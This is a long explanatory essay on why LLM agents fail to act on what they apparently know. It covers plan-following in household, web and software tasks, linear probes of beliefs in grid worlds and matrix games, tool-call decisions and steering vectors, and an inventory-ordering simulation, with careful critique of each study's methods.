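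The models kept 12% to 45% of their plans in simulated household tasks, software repairs and one set of web tasks, and 42% to 68% in another set of web tasks. They kept longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more.

Some decline is inevitable even if each step is no riskier than the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't correct its mistakes, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to $s$ is

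$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693. A constant risk of error per step roughly accounts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results in the household tasks, where it kept 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. It doesn't account for the results of Gemma 4 26B, which fell from 50% to 5% rather than to the roughly 36% that a constant risk would predict. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, but the risk per step can also rise as an agent goes along.

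Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after fifteen turns. The researchers then put wrong totals in the history of the models' own answers. The more errors the history contained, the more often a model got the hundredth turn wrong, and this happened in larger models too. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

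These models had the plan and all the facts, and could do each step. Their failure resembles the one van Duijn and colleagues describe, in which a model states an algorithm correctly but loses track while following it. It isn't much like akrasia, because the models worked only on the addition they were asked to do.

### Lapses and lack of skill

An agent can depart from a plan by not attempting a step it could have taken, as Larry does when he puts down the phone. It can also attempt the step and fail, like the man who reaches for the light and hits the alarm. The web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) mostly seem to have failed in the second way.

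Aghzal and colleagues gave agents plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts marked the essential stages of each task, the small model gpt-5-nano put these into words, and the researchers corrected the result, though they call the plans human-authored. The plans averaged about three steps. Agents running on gpt-5-nano completed every step of only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. These figures are approximate because gpt-5-nano also judged which steps were complete, and it agreed with a manual check in 41 of 50 cases.

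About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. In one run, which followed a plan the model had written itself, the agent had to choose the Great Escape park from a menu on the Six Flags website. It could open the menu but failed three times to select the park. Another agent had to filter by the Safety department, but it clicked a button labelled "Safety" that opened a page about the company's safety practices. Like Anscombe's shopper who picks up margarine thinking it is butter, this agent was trying to follow its instructions.

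A step such as "filter by department" also leaves the agent to work out which button does that. So some of these failures are failures of reasoning about means, which the plan left unfinished. This fits the finding that replanning once, after the agent had seen the site, substantially raised success.

The household tasks allow a rough test of how much lapses matter. Oota and colleagues also ran the models under a program that took them through a fixed plan in order and prevented them from skipping ahead. If lapses were the main problem, this should have helped a lot. It raised Gemma's success from 15% to 52%, but DeepSeek's only from 48% to 56%. DeepSeek still left at least one step unfinished in about 41% of tasks, either because it couldn't do the step or because it ran out of its 24 actions. On one set of web tasks, the fixed plan lowered DeepSeek's success from 47% to 37%. The paper's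 headline improvement on household tasks, from 48% to 92%, came from a different program that tried three or four plans, each from a fresh start, and kept the most promising result. That program gives an agent several chances to succeed as well as making it keep to a plan.

Better evidence of lapses comes from software repair. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported bugs. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. Agents often skipped the reproducing test or did steps out of order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures and raised success for all four models. A reminder can't give an agent a skill it lacks, so at least some of the departures must have happened because newer text in the prompt had weakened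 the plan's influence. In this respect the agents are more like the would-be author whose friend reminds him to write every morning than like the guest on the windowsill.

One model, DeepSeek-R1, also failed in a way that Wang's poker agents almost never did. When the plan left out the reproducing test, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 runs, so the harness couldn't carry out the actions it had stated.

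People can disagree about whether an agent has departed from its plan, and departing isn't always a mistake. Two people independently checked 100 of the household runs for Oota and colleagues, and they agreed in only 71 cases on whether the agent had kept to its plan. In the software repairs, GPT-5 mini tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy and to follow the plan more closely when the bug was hard, which looks more like good judgement than a lapse. Some agents that did follow the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing their patch without managing to pass it. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug, although Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have seen the solution in training.

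## Grid worlds, matrix games and tool calls: what the model represents before it acts

Poker agents and web agents write down a decision or a plan, so a researcher can compare it with what they do. But many agents write nothing before they act, and a written rationale may not reflect the computation behind the action. Several groups in 2026 therefore looked for information in agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They found that models often act badly even when their activations contain the information needed to act well. This is a knowing-doing gap only if a model knows whatever a researcher can extract from its activations.

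### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether these numbers carry the information that an agent in a game is holding a key. She runs the model on many prompts, some in which the agent has the key and some in which it doesn't, and records the activations at one point in the text. She then fits a probe:

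$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 when the agent has the key and close to 0 when it doesn't. It doesn't change the language model. If the probe is also accurate on prompts it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about whether the agent has the key.

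However, the probe may compute part of its answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. A chess program could find the best move from a photograph of a chessboard, but the photograph only shows where the pieces are. For this reason researchers often restrict themselves to linear probes like the one above, which can only add up weighted activations. Okcu and colleagues credit earlier work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang and by Yonatan Belinkov for the warning that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

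### The key, the door and the belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues put gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the prompt showed the whole grid as text and stated whether the agent had the key. The model wrote a rationale and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions and also made the model choose at each step without reasoning.

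To judge whether a move fitted what the model represented, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs and preferences. They used probes for the agent's position, the key and the door to estimate its beliefs, as probabilities over the 142 possible states of the game. They inferred its preferences from its own moves, using inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each state a value calculated from the model's activations, and adjusted the calculation until the model's moves tended to lead to high-valued states.

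Suppose the probes give a 0.6 probability that the agent is at position X and a 0.4 probability that it is at Y, and only two moves matter. The table shows the value of the state each move leads to.

| Move | From X (0.6) | From Y (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

An agent that knew its position would go up from X and right from Y, and would get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 on average. If the agent goes right without knowing, its expected regret is 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. It loses 1.6 of this because up was the better bet given its beliefs, and Okcu and colleagues call this part the belief-action gap. The remaining 0.8 is the value of better information, which the agent would have lost even if it had gone up. In general, if $q$ is the belief, $V(s,a)$ is the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and $a_t$ is the action taken,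 then

$$\text{belief-action gap} = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a_t)]$$

$$\text{value of better information} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\max_{a} V(s,a)\big] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a)]$$

and the two add up to the expected regret. In the example, an agent that goes up still has a regret of 0.8, but its belief-action gap is zero.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
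|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by more than 40%, while the beliefs the probes decoded became less certain. The gap also fell in states the probes had not been fitted to, from 0.316 to 0.199. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the beliefs.

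The growing uncertainty is probably in the probes more than in the agent. The position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. But the model can't have lost track of its position in any ordinary sense, because it can still draw on the grid in the prompt at every token. The probes read only the last three tokens of the prompt or of the rationale, and the last tokens of a rationale may carry little information about the map. When the researchers asked the model about neighbouring walls in fifteen states, it was right every time, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. So part of the measured value of better information reflects information the probes couldn't read.

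The inferred preferences are weaker still. They predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from held-out states after reasoning and 29.2% without it, where guessing among four moves would get 25%. So a claim that a move went against the model's preferences relies on an account of those preferences that mispredicts most of its moves. In a separate analysis of how the model's choice developed during reasoning, the move it favoured was optimal 76.7% of the time, so assuming that the model wants to take the shortest route to the goal might well predict its behaviour better.

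As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to moves in a separate grid with four rooms. Values fitted to the model's moves predicted 45.4% of its held-out moves, while values fitted to an optimal planner's moves predicted 96.0% of the planner's. They take this to show that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the model's behaviour shows. However, the optimal move depends only on the state, so a procedure that can tell the states apart can learn the right moves from the planner, even if the language model never worked them out.

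Inferring preferences from behaviour also hides some failures. An agent that always ran away from the goal would be assigned values that favoured running away, so it would show little or no gap. If we inferred Larry's wants in this way, putting down the phone would count as evidence that he didn't want dinner. Because the researchers fitted one set of values to the moves without reasoning and another to the moves after it, 0.467 and 0.268 are not strictly in the same units. However, they tried several settings for how sharply values determine choices, and the gap fell under all of them. They also describe the values as an inferred structure, not the model's true value function.

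The study's plainest evidence is three decisions in which the model walked into a wall but, when the researchers asked whether that direction was blocked, correctly answered yes. This evidence doesn't depend on probes or inferred values. The researchers chose these cases from a small set of failures, so they don't show how often this happens. They also asked in a separate query, so the model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked.

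### Choices that settle before the model states them

The rationales in the grid had a median length of 1,480 tokens, which was long enough for Okcu and colleagues to follow a choice as it formed. They cut each rationale at up to 80 points, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the rationale to 0.92 in the last quarter.

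Commitment here means the earliest point after which the most probable move never changes again. The median decision reached that point 49% of the way through the rationale, and the most probable move changed about six times on average before then. In 753 decisions, the rationale also contained an identifiable sentence committing to the final move. The most probable move settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

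In the grid, the model would usually have made the same move if the researchers had stopped it hundreds of tokens earlier, so it may have decided before it stated a decision. In Wang's poker simulator, the stated decision almost always matched the move, but that left open whether stating it had any effect.

But "commitment" is a strong word for what they measured, since they can identify the point only in hindsight. Any series of preferences has a last change, even if the model decided nothing there. Even when the model gave more than 0.9 to its eventual move, it later switched at least once in 8.9% of cases. Similarly, a woman comparing two restaurants might have named the Italian one at any time in the last ten minutes if pressed, but if she was still reading the menus, she had a preference and had not yet decided.

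The model also kept working on the problem after its preference settled. The share of sentences devoted to solving the problem rose from 25% to 45%, while the share that merely described the grid fell from 68% to 29%. A language model labelled the sentences, and the researchers had checked its labels against their own.

A settled preference was also easy to overturn. The researchers inserted a sentence into the rationale in which the model appeared to double-check the grid and declare its second choice correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. In another test, they joined the prompt from one decision to part of the rationale from another. The model gave the rationale's move a probability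 of 0.60 to 0.67 and the prompt's move 0.13 to 0.17. So the text of the rationale, including its second half, influences the action. On Bratman's account, an intention lets a person stop deliberating, but the model's early preference doesn't seem to have that effect.

Changes in the model's preferred move rarely came with changes in its answers about the grid. At many points the researchers asked it six questions, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the model went from right to wrong or wrong to right on one of these questions in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. Okcu and colleagues conclude that corrected beliefs explain few of the changes. That follows for beliefs about the immediate surroundings, but finding a route to the key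 also means working out where a series of moves leads. A model that revises its route while its beliefs about the walls stay the same is still reasoning about the means, not departing from a conclusion.

### Playing against an opponent whose habits the model can represent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies similar methods to games with hidden information, mainly using three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In its matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and their payoffs depend on both choices. The prompt lists the payoffs and the previous rounds, and the model replies with a single letter.

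Suppose the model receives 8 for playing A if the opponent also plays A, and 1 if the opponent plays B. Playing B gives the model 4 either way. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, playing A gives the model an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, so it should play A. If the opponent plays A only 30% of the time, the average falls to 3.1 and the model should play B. The opponent in the experiment chose at random with fixed probabilities, which the model had to estimate from past rounds.

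The researchers used linear probes to decode the models' beliefs about hidden information, then compared these with the beliefs the models stated when asked. In the matrix games, they tested beliefs about the opponent's probabilities and the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In a simplified poker game, they tested beliefs about an opponent's card. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. The researchers tested beliefs about the word and about which player didn't know it. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in every test except the one on the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

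This comparison favours the probes, which learned from many games labelled with the correct answers, while the models had to answer without practice. The researchers therefore trained another linear predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves, without using the model's activations. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, while the probe did much better, so the language model must have done some of the computation needed to find it. But the predictor came close to the probe in estimating the opponent's probabilities, which is unsurprising because the estimate is little more than the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A.

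Sobotka and colleagues then calculated that always giving the best reply to the decoded belief about the opponent would raise the model's expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games. That figure can include games with very small gains, because they compared the best reply with the model's probabilities for A and B. A model that gave the right letter a probability of 0.97 would still gain a little from raising it to 1. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's payoffs were only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible, and acting on the decoded beliefs would have closed nearly all of the remaining distance. The researchers also found that the models did worse than the best reply when they always played their most probable letter.

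Part of this loss is unrelated to the model's beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10, and in half of such games one letter gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 where A would yield 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare numbers in the prompt, which is a failure of practical reasoning but not a failure to act on its beliefs about the opponent.

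The models were also biased towards particular letters. Llama 3.1 70B often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but was much less reliable when the best reply was B. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first. This is a poor match for akrasia, because Aristotle's akratic has an appetite for the sweet thing in front of him, whereas the model gets nothing from the letter itself.

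Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably and weakened the bias towards A, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. It should have helped if the models had simply failed to use the belief when choosing. With both the payoffs and the opponent's probabilities in the prompt, the model still had to combine these two premises and answer with one letter, so the missing step may be the arithmetic.

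Results from newer models support this. GPT-5.4 mini also answered without reasoning, but the best reply to its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of the two-action games. That share rose to 28.1% in the three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, showed little of the letter bias.

### Needing a calculator and calling one

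Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models call tools when they need them, defining need separately for each model. They had the model answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, where the tool was a calculator, the model's action did not match its need in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases, depending on the model. On 817 factual questions, where the tool was a search engine, the mismatch rate was 30.8% to 41.8%.

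| Arithmetic problems | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

An unnecessary tool call is like using a calculator for a sum you could do unaided. It wastes a little effort but is still an effective means to the right answer, and the instrumental principle doesn't forbid unnecessary means. More than nine in ten of Qwen3-8B's mismatches are of this harmless kind. The Llama models' mismatches are mostly missing calls, which are a better candidate for a knowing-doing gap, provided the models in some sense recognised that they needed help.

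To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the model needed the tool and another to detect whether it was about to call it. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe correctly detected whether the tool was needed, but the model's action didn't match. They conclude that most of the error arises between recognition and action. Mismatches also occurred when the probe was confident.

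They also tried to fix the mismatches. On questions kept out of training, they forced the model to call the tool when the probe indicated need and to answer directly when it didn't. Mismatches in arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Since the model now did whatever the probe indicated, the remaining mismatches are the probe's mistakes. The probe was therefore much better than the model at identifying when a call was needed.

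The results were different when Cheng and colleagues asked the models to answer yes or no, before solving each problem, to whether a tool was necessary. As with Wang's poker agents, the answers were often wrong, but the models usually acted on them. Answer and action differed in only 2.1% to 19.6% of the arithmetic problems. Being asked also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator in 49% of the problems, so its answers are a doubtful guide to what it would have done if it had not been asked.

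Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six models on a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, looking up facts and predicting what a program would print. In 89% to 96% of pairs, their probes scored a task where the model needed a tool higher than one where it didn't. The probes did nearly as well among tasks of the same difficulty, so they weren't merely separating easy tasks from hard ones.

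Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models to use tools sparingly also cut calls, but it suppressed necessary ones too.

They also found a clear split between what the models said they would do and what they did. When the researchers told the two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models wrote that they would call one and then almost never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. This seems similar to DeepSeek-R1's problem in the software repairs, where it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text. The models were apparently trying to make the call but got the form wrong.

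### Does decodable mean known?

The title of the paper by Sun and colleagues says that agents "already know" when to call tools, but a probe could predict when a tool is needed even if the model doesn't know, because the probe learns from labels that the model never sees. A teacher who has marked hundreds of a pupil's sums can predict that he will get a new three-digit multiplication wrong. The pupil can also see that it is a three-digit multiplication, but he may not know that he usually gets them wrong. Similarly, a model's activations may represent a premise, such as the size of the numbers in a problem, while only the probe's weights link large numbers to the conclusion that the model needs a calculator.

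Cheng and colleagues' results fit this worry. Their probes detect the need for a tool more easily in arithmetic, where long expressions and large numbers are visible signs of difficulty, than in factual questions, where the wording offers few such signs. A predictor trained only on visible features, like the one Sobotka and colleagues built for their games, would help show whether the probes rely on those features, but Cheng and colleagues don't report one.

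Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense, for an estimate of a hidden fact that matters to the choice, and they say that it needn't match what philosophers mean. They define a model's internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe can read just before the model acts, and they don't assume that the model uses it. Their main argument for calling this a belief is that every later part of the model begins by taking weighted sums of the same activations, so anything a linear probe can read is available to those parts in a single step. They conclude that a model that doesn't use this information has failed to turn it into good action.

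That is a good argument that the information is available. However, a later part of the model could take the right weighted sum only if training had given it the right weights. If Larry has a phone book open in front of him, he can easily find the restaurant's number, but he doesn't know it until he does. Aristotle's akratic, by contrast, has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it. A probe can't distinguish these two cases.

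A model can also act well when a probe finds little. In one set of matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues used two types of opponent with different payoffs. Their probes had great difficulty identifying the opponent's type, yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best reply to the true type 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model chose its action directly from the past moves and payoffs, without representing the type at all.

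Changing a model's activations is a better way to test whether it uses a piece of information than reading them, because altering the representation of information the model uses should alter its action. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests the model makes some use of the belief, though not much.

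Okcu and colleagues had less success in the grid. They edited a stretch of activations from which they could read how settled the model's decision was. Pushing it towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. They stress that these results don't show the model doesn't use the information, since other edits might work.

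Cheng and colleagues changed the activations only along the direction that predicts a call, and this corrected nearly all the mismatched calls in arithmetic. They didn't try the direction that predicts need because, they argued, no output would show whether the model's recognition had changed. They accept that their evidence about recognition is only correlational. But if changing the activations along the need direction had changed how often the model called the tool, that would have been evidence that the model uses that direction.

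Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They found coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", made the model reply in text instead of calling a tool. They measured the difference in Qwen3-8B's activations between the two prompts at the last position before the reply, and averaged it over 300 such pairs. Adding this average, which they call the tool-call vector, to the activations for "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from those for "write" prompts stopped every call.

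The researchers had selected pairs in which the verb made a difference, so they also tested the vector in long customer-service conversations with many tools. Adding it made the model call a tool at 70.0% of the points where it would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. They found similar vectors in six other models, though the one in Granite-3.3-8B was much less effective on requests without an explicit instruction to act.

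This vector clearly affects what the model does, but it doesn't represent whether the model needs a tool. Gong and colleagues didn't measure need, and a request to discuss code differs from a request to write it mainly in what the user wants. The strongest evidence that the model uses a state it represents is therefore for a state already close to the action. If there is a knowing-doing gap here, the need signal would have to be the model's knowledge, but the evidence mostly shows that a probe can read that signal.

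Gong and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the unnecessary calls. The prompt's instructions on how to format a tool call gave the model a strong tendency to make one, and a verb like "discuss" worked by suppressing that tendency. The probability of a call was above 0.99 with only the formatting instructions, even for requests to discuss or analyse, and close to zero when the prompt had the role instructions and tool description but no formatting instructions. If the same tendency operates in arithmetic, Qwen3-8B may have called the calculator for sums it could do unaided because the prompt showed it how to make a call.

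## Twenty-six weeks of inventory orders: correct diagnosis and costly response

Sagar Deb and Ashwanth Krishnan published *STOCKTAKE*, an inventory simulation, in July 2026 to find out why agents lose money on long tasks. An agent may misread its situation, or read it correctly and respond badly. The agent must explain its thinking in the same tool call that places its order, so researchers don't have to decode its beliefs from activations. They found that four recent models were about equally good at naming what was going wrong, but two of them did worse on average than a simple rule that ignored the warning signs.

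### The importer's week

For 26 weeks, the agent orders stock for an electronics importer and tries to minimize the total cost. It starts with 80 units, and customers normally want about 20 a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal costs $4 and takes three weeks, while the route around the Cape costs $6 and takes four. The agent can also fly in up to 20 units a week at $15 each. These arrive the next week and bypass the port. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every sale missed for lack of stock costs $20.

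Six hidden processes affect these costs: demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the canal. The agent sees only weekly symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Some symptoms are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and canal traffic falls as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent can pay for a briefing on the canal or an audit of the supplier. It can also lock in the current freight rate for free, or pay $40 to have an arriving batch inspected.

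The prompt explains the costs and the available actions and describes each process in general terms, but gives no advice on strategy. The agent's actions don't affect the hidden processes, so every model faces the same shocks in a given scenario. Of the fifty scenarios, twelve have short, separate shocks, fifteen have long port congestion that overlaps with a rise in demand, and twenty-three have three or more problems at once.

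### The two reference policies

Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two policies. One of them ignores the symptoms and orders enough each week to bring the units in stock and on order up to a fixed target:

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average weekly demand of 20, $\sigma$ is its typical variation of 4, and $L$ is four weeks, which covers the voyage and the wait until the next order. The safety factor $z$ is 1.67, because a missed sale costs twenty times as much as keeping a unit for a week. The target is therefore about 93 units, with 80 for expected demand and 13 in reserve. *AIM-Bench* (2025), an earlier test of models as inventory managers, includes the simplest form of this trade-off. A seller orders once for a single period, losing sales if the order is too small and being left with obsolete stock if it is too large.

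The other policy receives the same weekly figures as the agent and uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities as symptoms appear. Suppose the canal is in a tense state that has a 50% chance of turning into a closure and a 20% chance of turning into a false alarm. If traffic then collapses, the probability of a real closure is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The policy tracks such probabilities for all six processes, simulates about 200 ways the remaining weeks could go, and chooses the option with the lowest average cost from a short list.

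The skill score places the agent's cost between those of the two policies:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{fixed rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{fixed rule}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}}$$

In one scenario the fixed rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude saved $562 and the Bayesian policy saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. An agent that does worse than the fixed rule gets a negative score. Agents beat the Bayesian policy in 33 of the 196 runs that could be scored.

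A poor score is harder to interpret when the reference policy has information the agents lack. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents running a simulated supermarket with a policy that reads supplier quality directly, while the agents had to infer it from returns and reviews. The policy finished with a net worth of about 131,500, and the best agent with about 24,400. An agent that bought from a bad supplier may not have known the supplier was bad, or may have known and still preferred the low price. The difference in net worth includes both kinds of failure.

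The Bayesian policy in *STOCKTAKE* has no such view of the hidden state, so a lack of evidence can't excuse an agent's failures. But an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, so the skill score can't isolate failures of action without the written rationales, which show what the agent believed.

### What the models named and what they spent

A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, read each week's rationale and listed the processes that the agent described as current problems. Deb and Krishnan ran each of the four models once in every scenario, for 200 runs in all.

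| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problems named | 88% | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| Average delay in naming (weeks) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mean skill | 0.49 | 0.62 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Median skill | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Scenarios where it beat the fixed rule | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Correctly diagnosed weeks with a stockout, all scenarios | 34% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
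| The same, scenarios with long congestion | 43% | 37% | 40% | 34% |

DeepSeek beat the fixed rule more often than not, so its negative average comes from a minority of very expensive runs. Grok usually lost to the rule.

The stockout rates partly reflect how severe the weeks were, so they don't directly measure knowing without doing. Every model ran out of stock more often in the stressed weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed. For Claude the rates were 34% and 19%. Diagnosing a problem presumably doesn't cause stockouts, but severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause them.

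The naming rates depend on the grader. A second model graded a sample of 100 weeks and agreed with gpt-5-mini on the exact list of problems in only 43% of them. The results depend on which of the real problems the agent had named, and on that the two graders agreed in 89% of the weeks. The agents may also have noticed problems they didn't write down, so the true detection rates could be somewhat higher.

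### What a diagnosis leaves open

Suppose an agent has correctly worked out that the port is congested. It will have no stock next week, when customers will want 20 units, and a ship carrying 20 is waiting for a berth. A new sea order would arrive too late. The agent can fly in 20 units for $300 or wait for the ship. If the ship gets in on time, the agent will have 20 spare units, which will save it $80 on a later sea order.

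| | Ship stays stuck | Ship gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in 20 units | $300 | $220 |
| Wait | $400 | $0 |

Leaving holding costs aside, flying is cheaper on average only if the ship has more than a 69% chance of staying stuck. At 50%, flying costs $260 on average and waiting costs $200. At 90%, flying costs $292 and waiting costs $360. The port is congested in both cases, so the diagnosis is the same, but it is better to wait in the first case and fly in the second.

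The agent also has to decide whether to keep ordering by sea. A unit that spends three weeks at sea and one more held at the port costs $4 to ship, $4 to hold and $2 in port charges, or $10 in total. A missed sale costs twice that, so the agent should usually keep ordering during the congestion if it expects to need the stock afterwards.

### Doing too much and doing too little

DeepSeek and Grok named problems fastest but scored worst. They were only about a tenth of a week faster, which is too little to have helped or hurt them much. Deb and Krishnan think these models lost money by overreacting to the problems they noticed.

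In one scenario, the canal closed in weeks 4 and 5. DeepSeek recognised the closure in week 4 and the reopening in week 6. Within two weeks of the diagnosis, it had locked its freight rate, flown in units and ordered 80 more, with 117 already on the way. Together, these 197 units would cover nearly ten weeks of normal demand. The agent finished with a skill of −1.45, although a customs hold at the port in weeks 6 and 7 may have added to its costs.

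Overreaction would explain why DeepSeek and Grok had high costs but few stockouts. However, the evidence for it comes from reading individual runs, because Deb and Krishnan didn't break down these two models' costs. They also didn't report how often the models named problems that didn't exist. A model that reports problems on little evidence will tend to name real ones quickly, but will also pay for protection it doesn't need. If DeepSeek or Grok did this, it was partly misreading the situation after all.

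The evidence of overreaction is stronger for Claude, which had the second-best score. In each of the nine scenarios where its costs were higher than the fixed rule's, it spent more on air freight than the difference. About nine in ten of those flights coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly overpaying to deal with real problems.

Claude also made the opposite mistake. In a scenario where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24, it predicted the congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order, planning to look again "once conditions hopefully ease". By week 22 it had no stock, but it again ordered nothing by sea because it counted the 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover. Most of those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed, and because demand had risen to about 30 a week, they would have lasted only three and a half weeks. A sea order in week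 22 could not have arrived before week 25, so the stockouts in weeks 22 to 24 resulted from earlier decisions. The stockout measure still counts each of those weeks.

GPT-5.4 made little use of the protective measures. In 63% of the scenarios where product quality got out of control, it never ordered an inspection, although it named the problem in its rationales. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to respond, but given the prices, skipping the inspection often seems sensible. At the worst quality level, 6% of units are defective, so a batch of 20 contains 1.2 defective units on average, and an inspection recovers about 70% of them, or 0.84. Each recovered unit saves $15 in rework and at most $20 for a missed sale, so the inspection saves at most about $29. It costs $40, so it is worth ordering only for larger batches.

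### Did the models know the means?

The models knew what each action did and what it cost, because the prompt included this information. They usually also knew what had gone wrong. It is much less clear that they knew which response was worth its cost, and nobody asked them. When Claude let its stock run out, it was acting on a bad conclusion about what to do. Its order matched its stated reasoning, as Gemma's choice to press green did in the bandit test.

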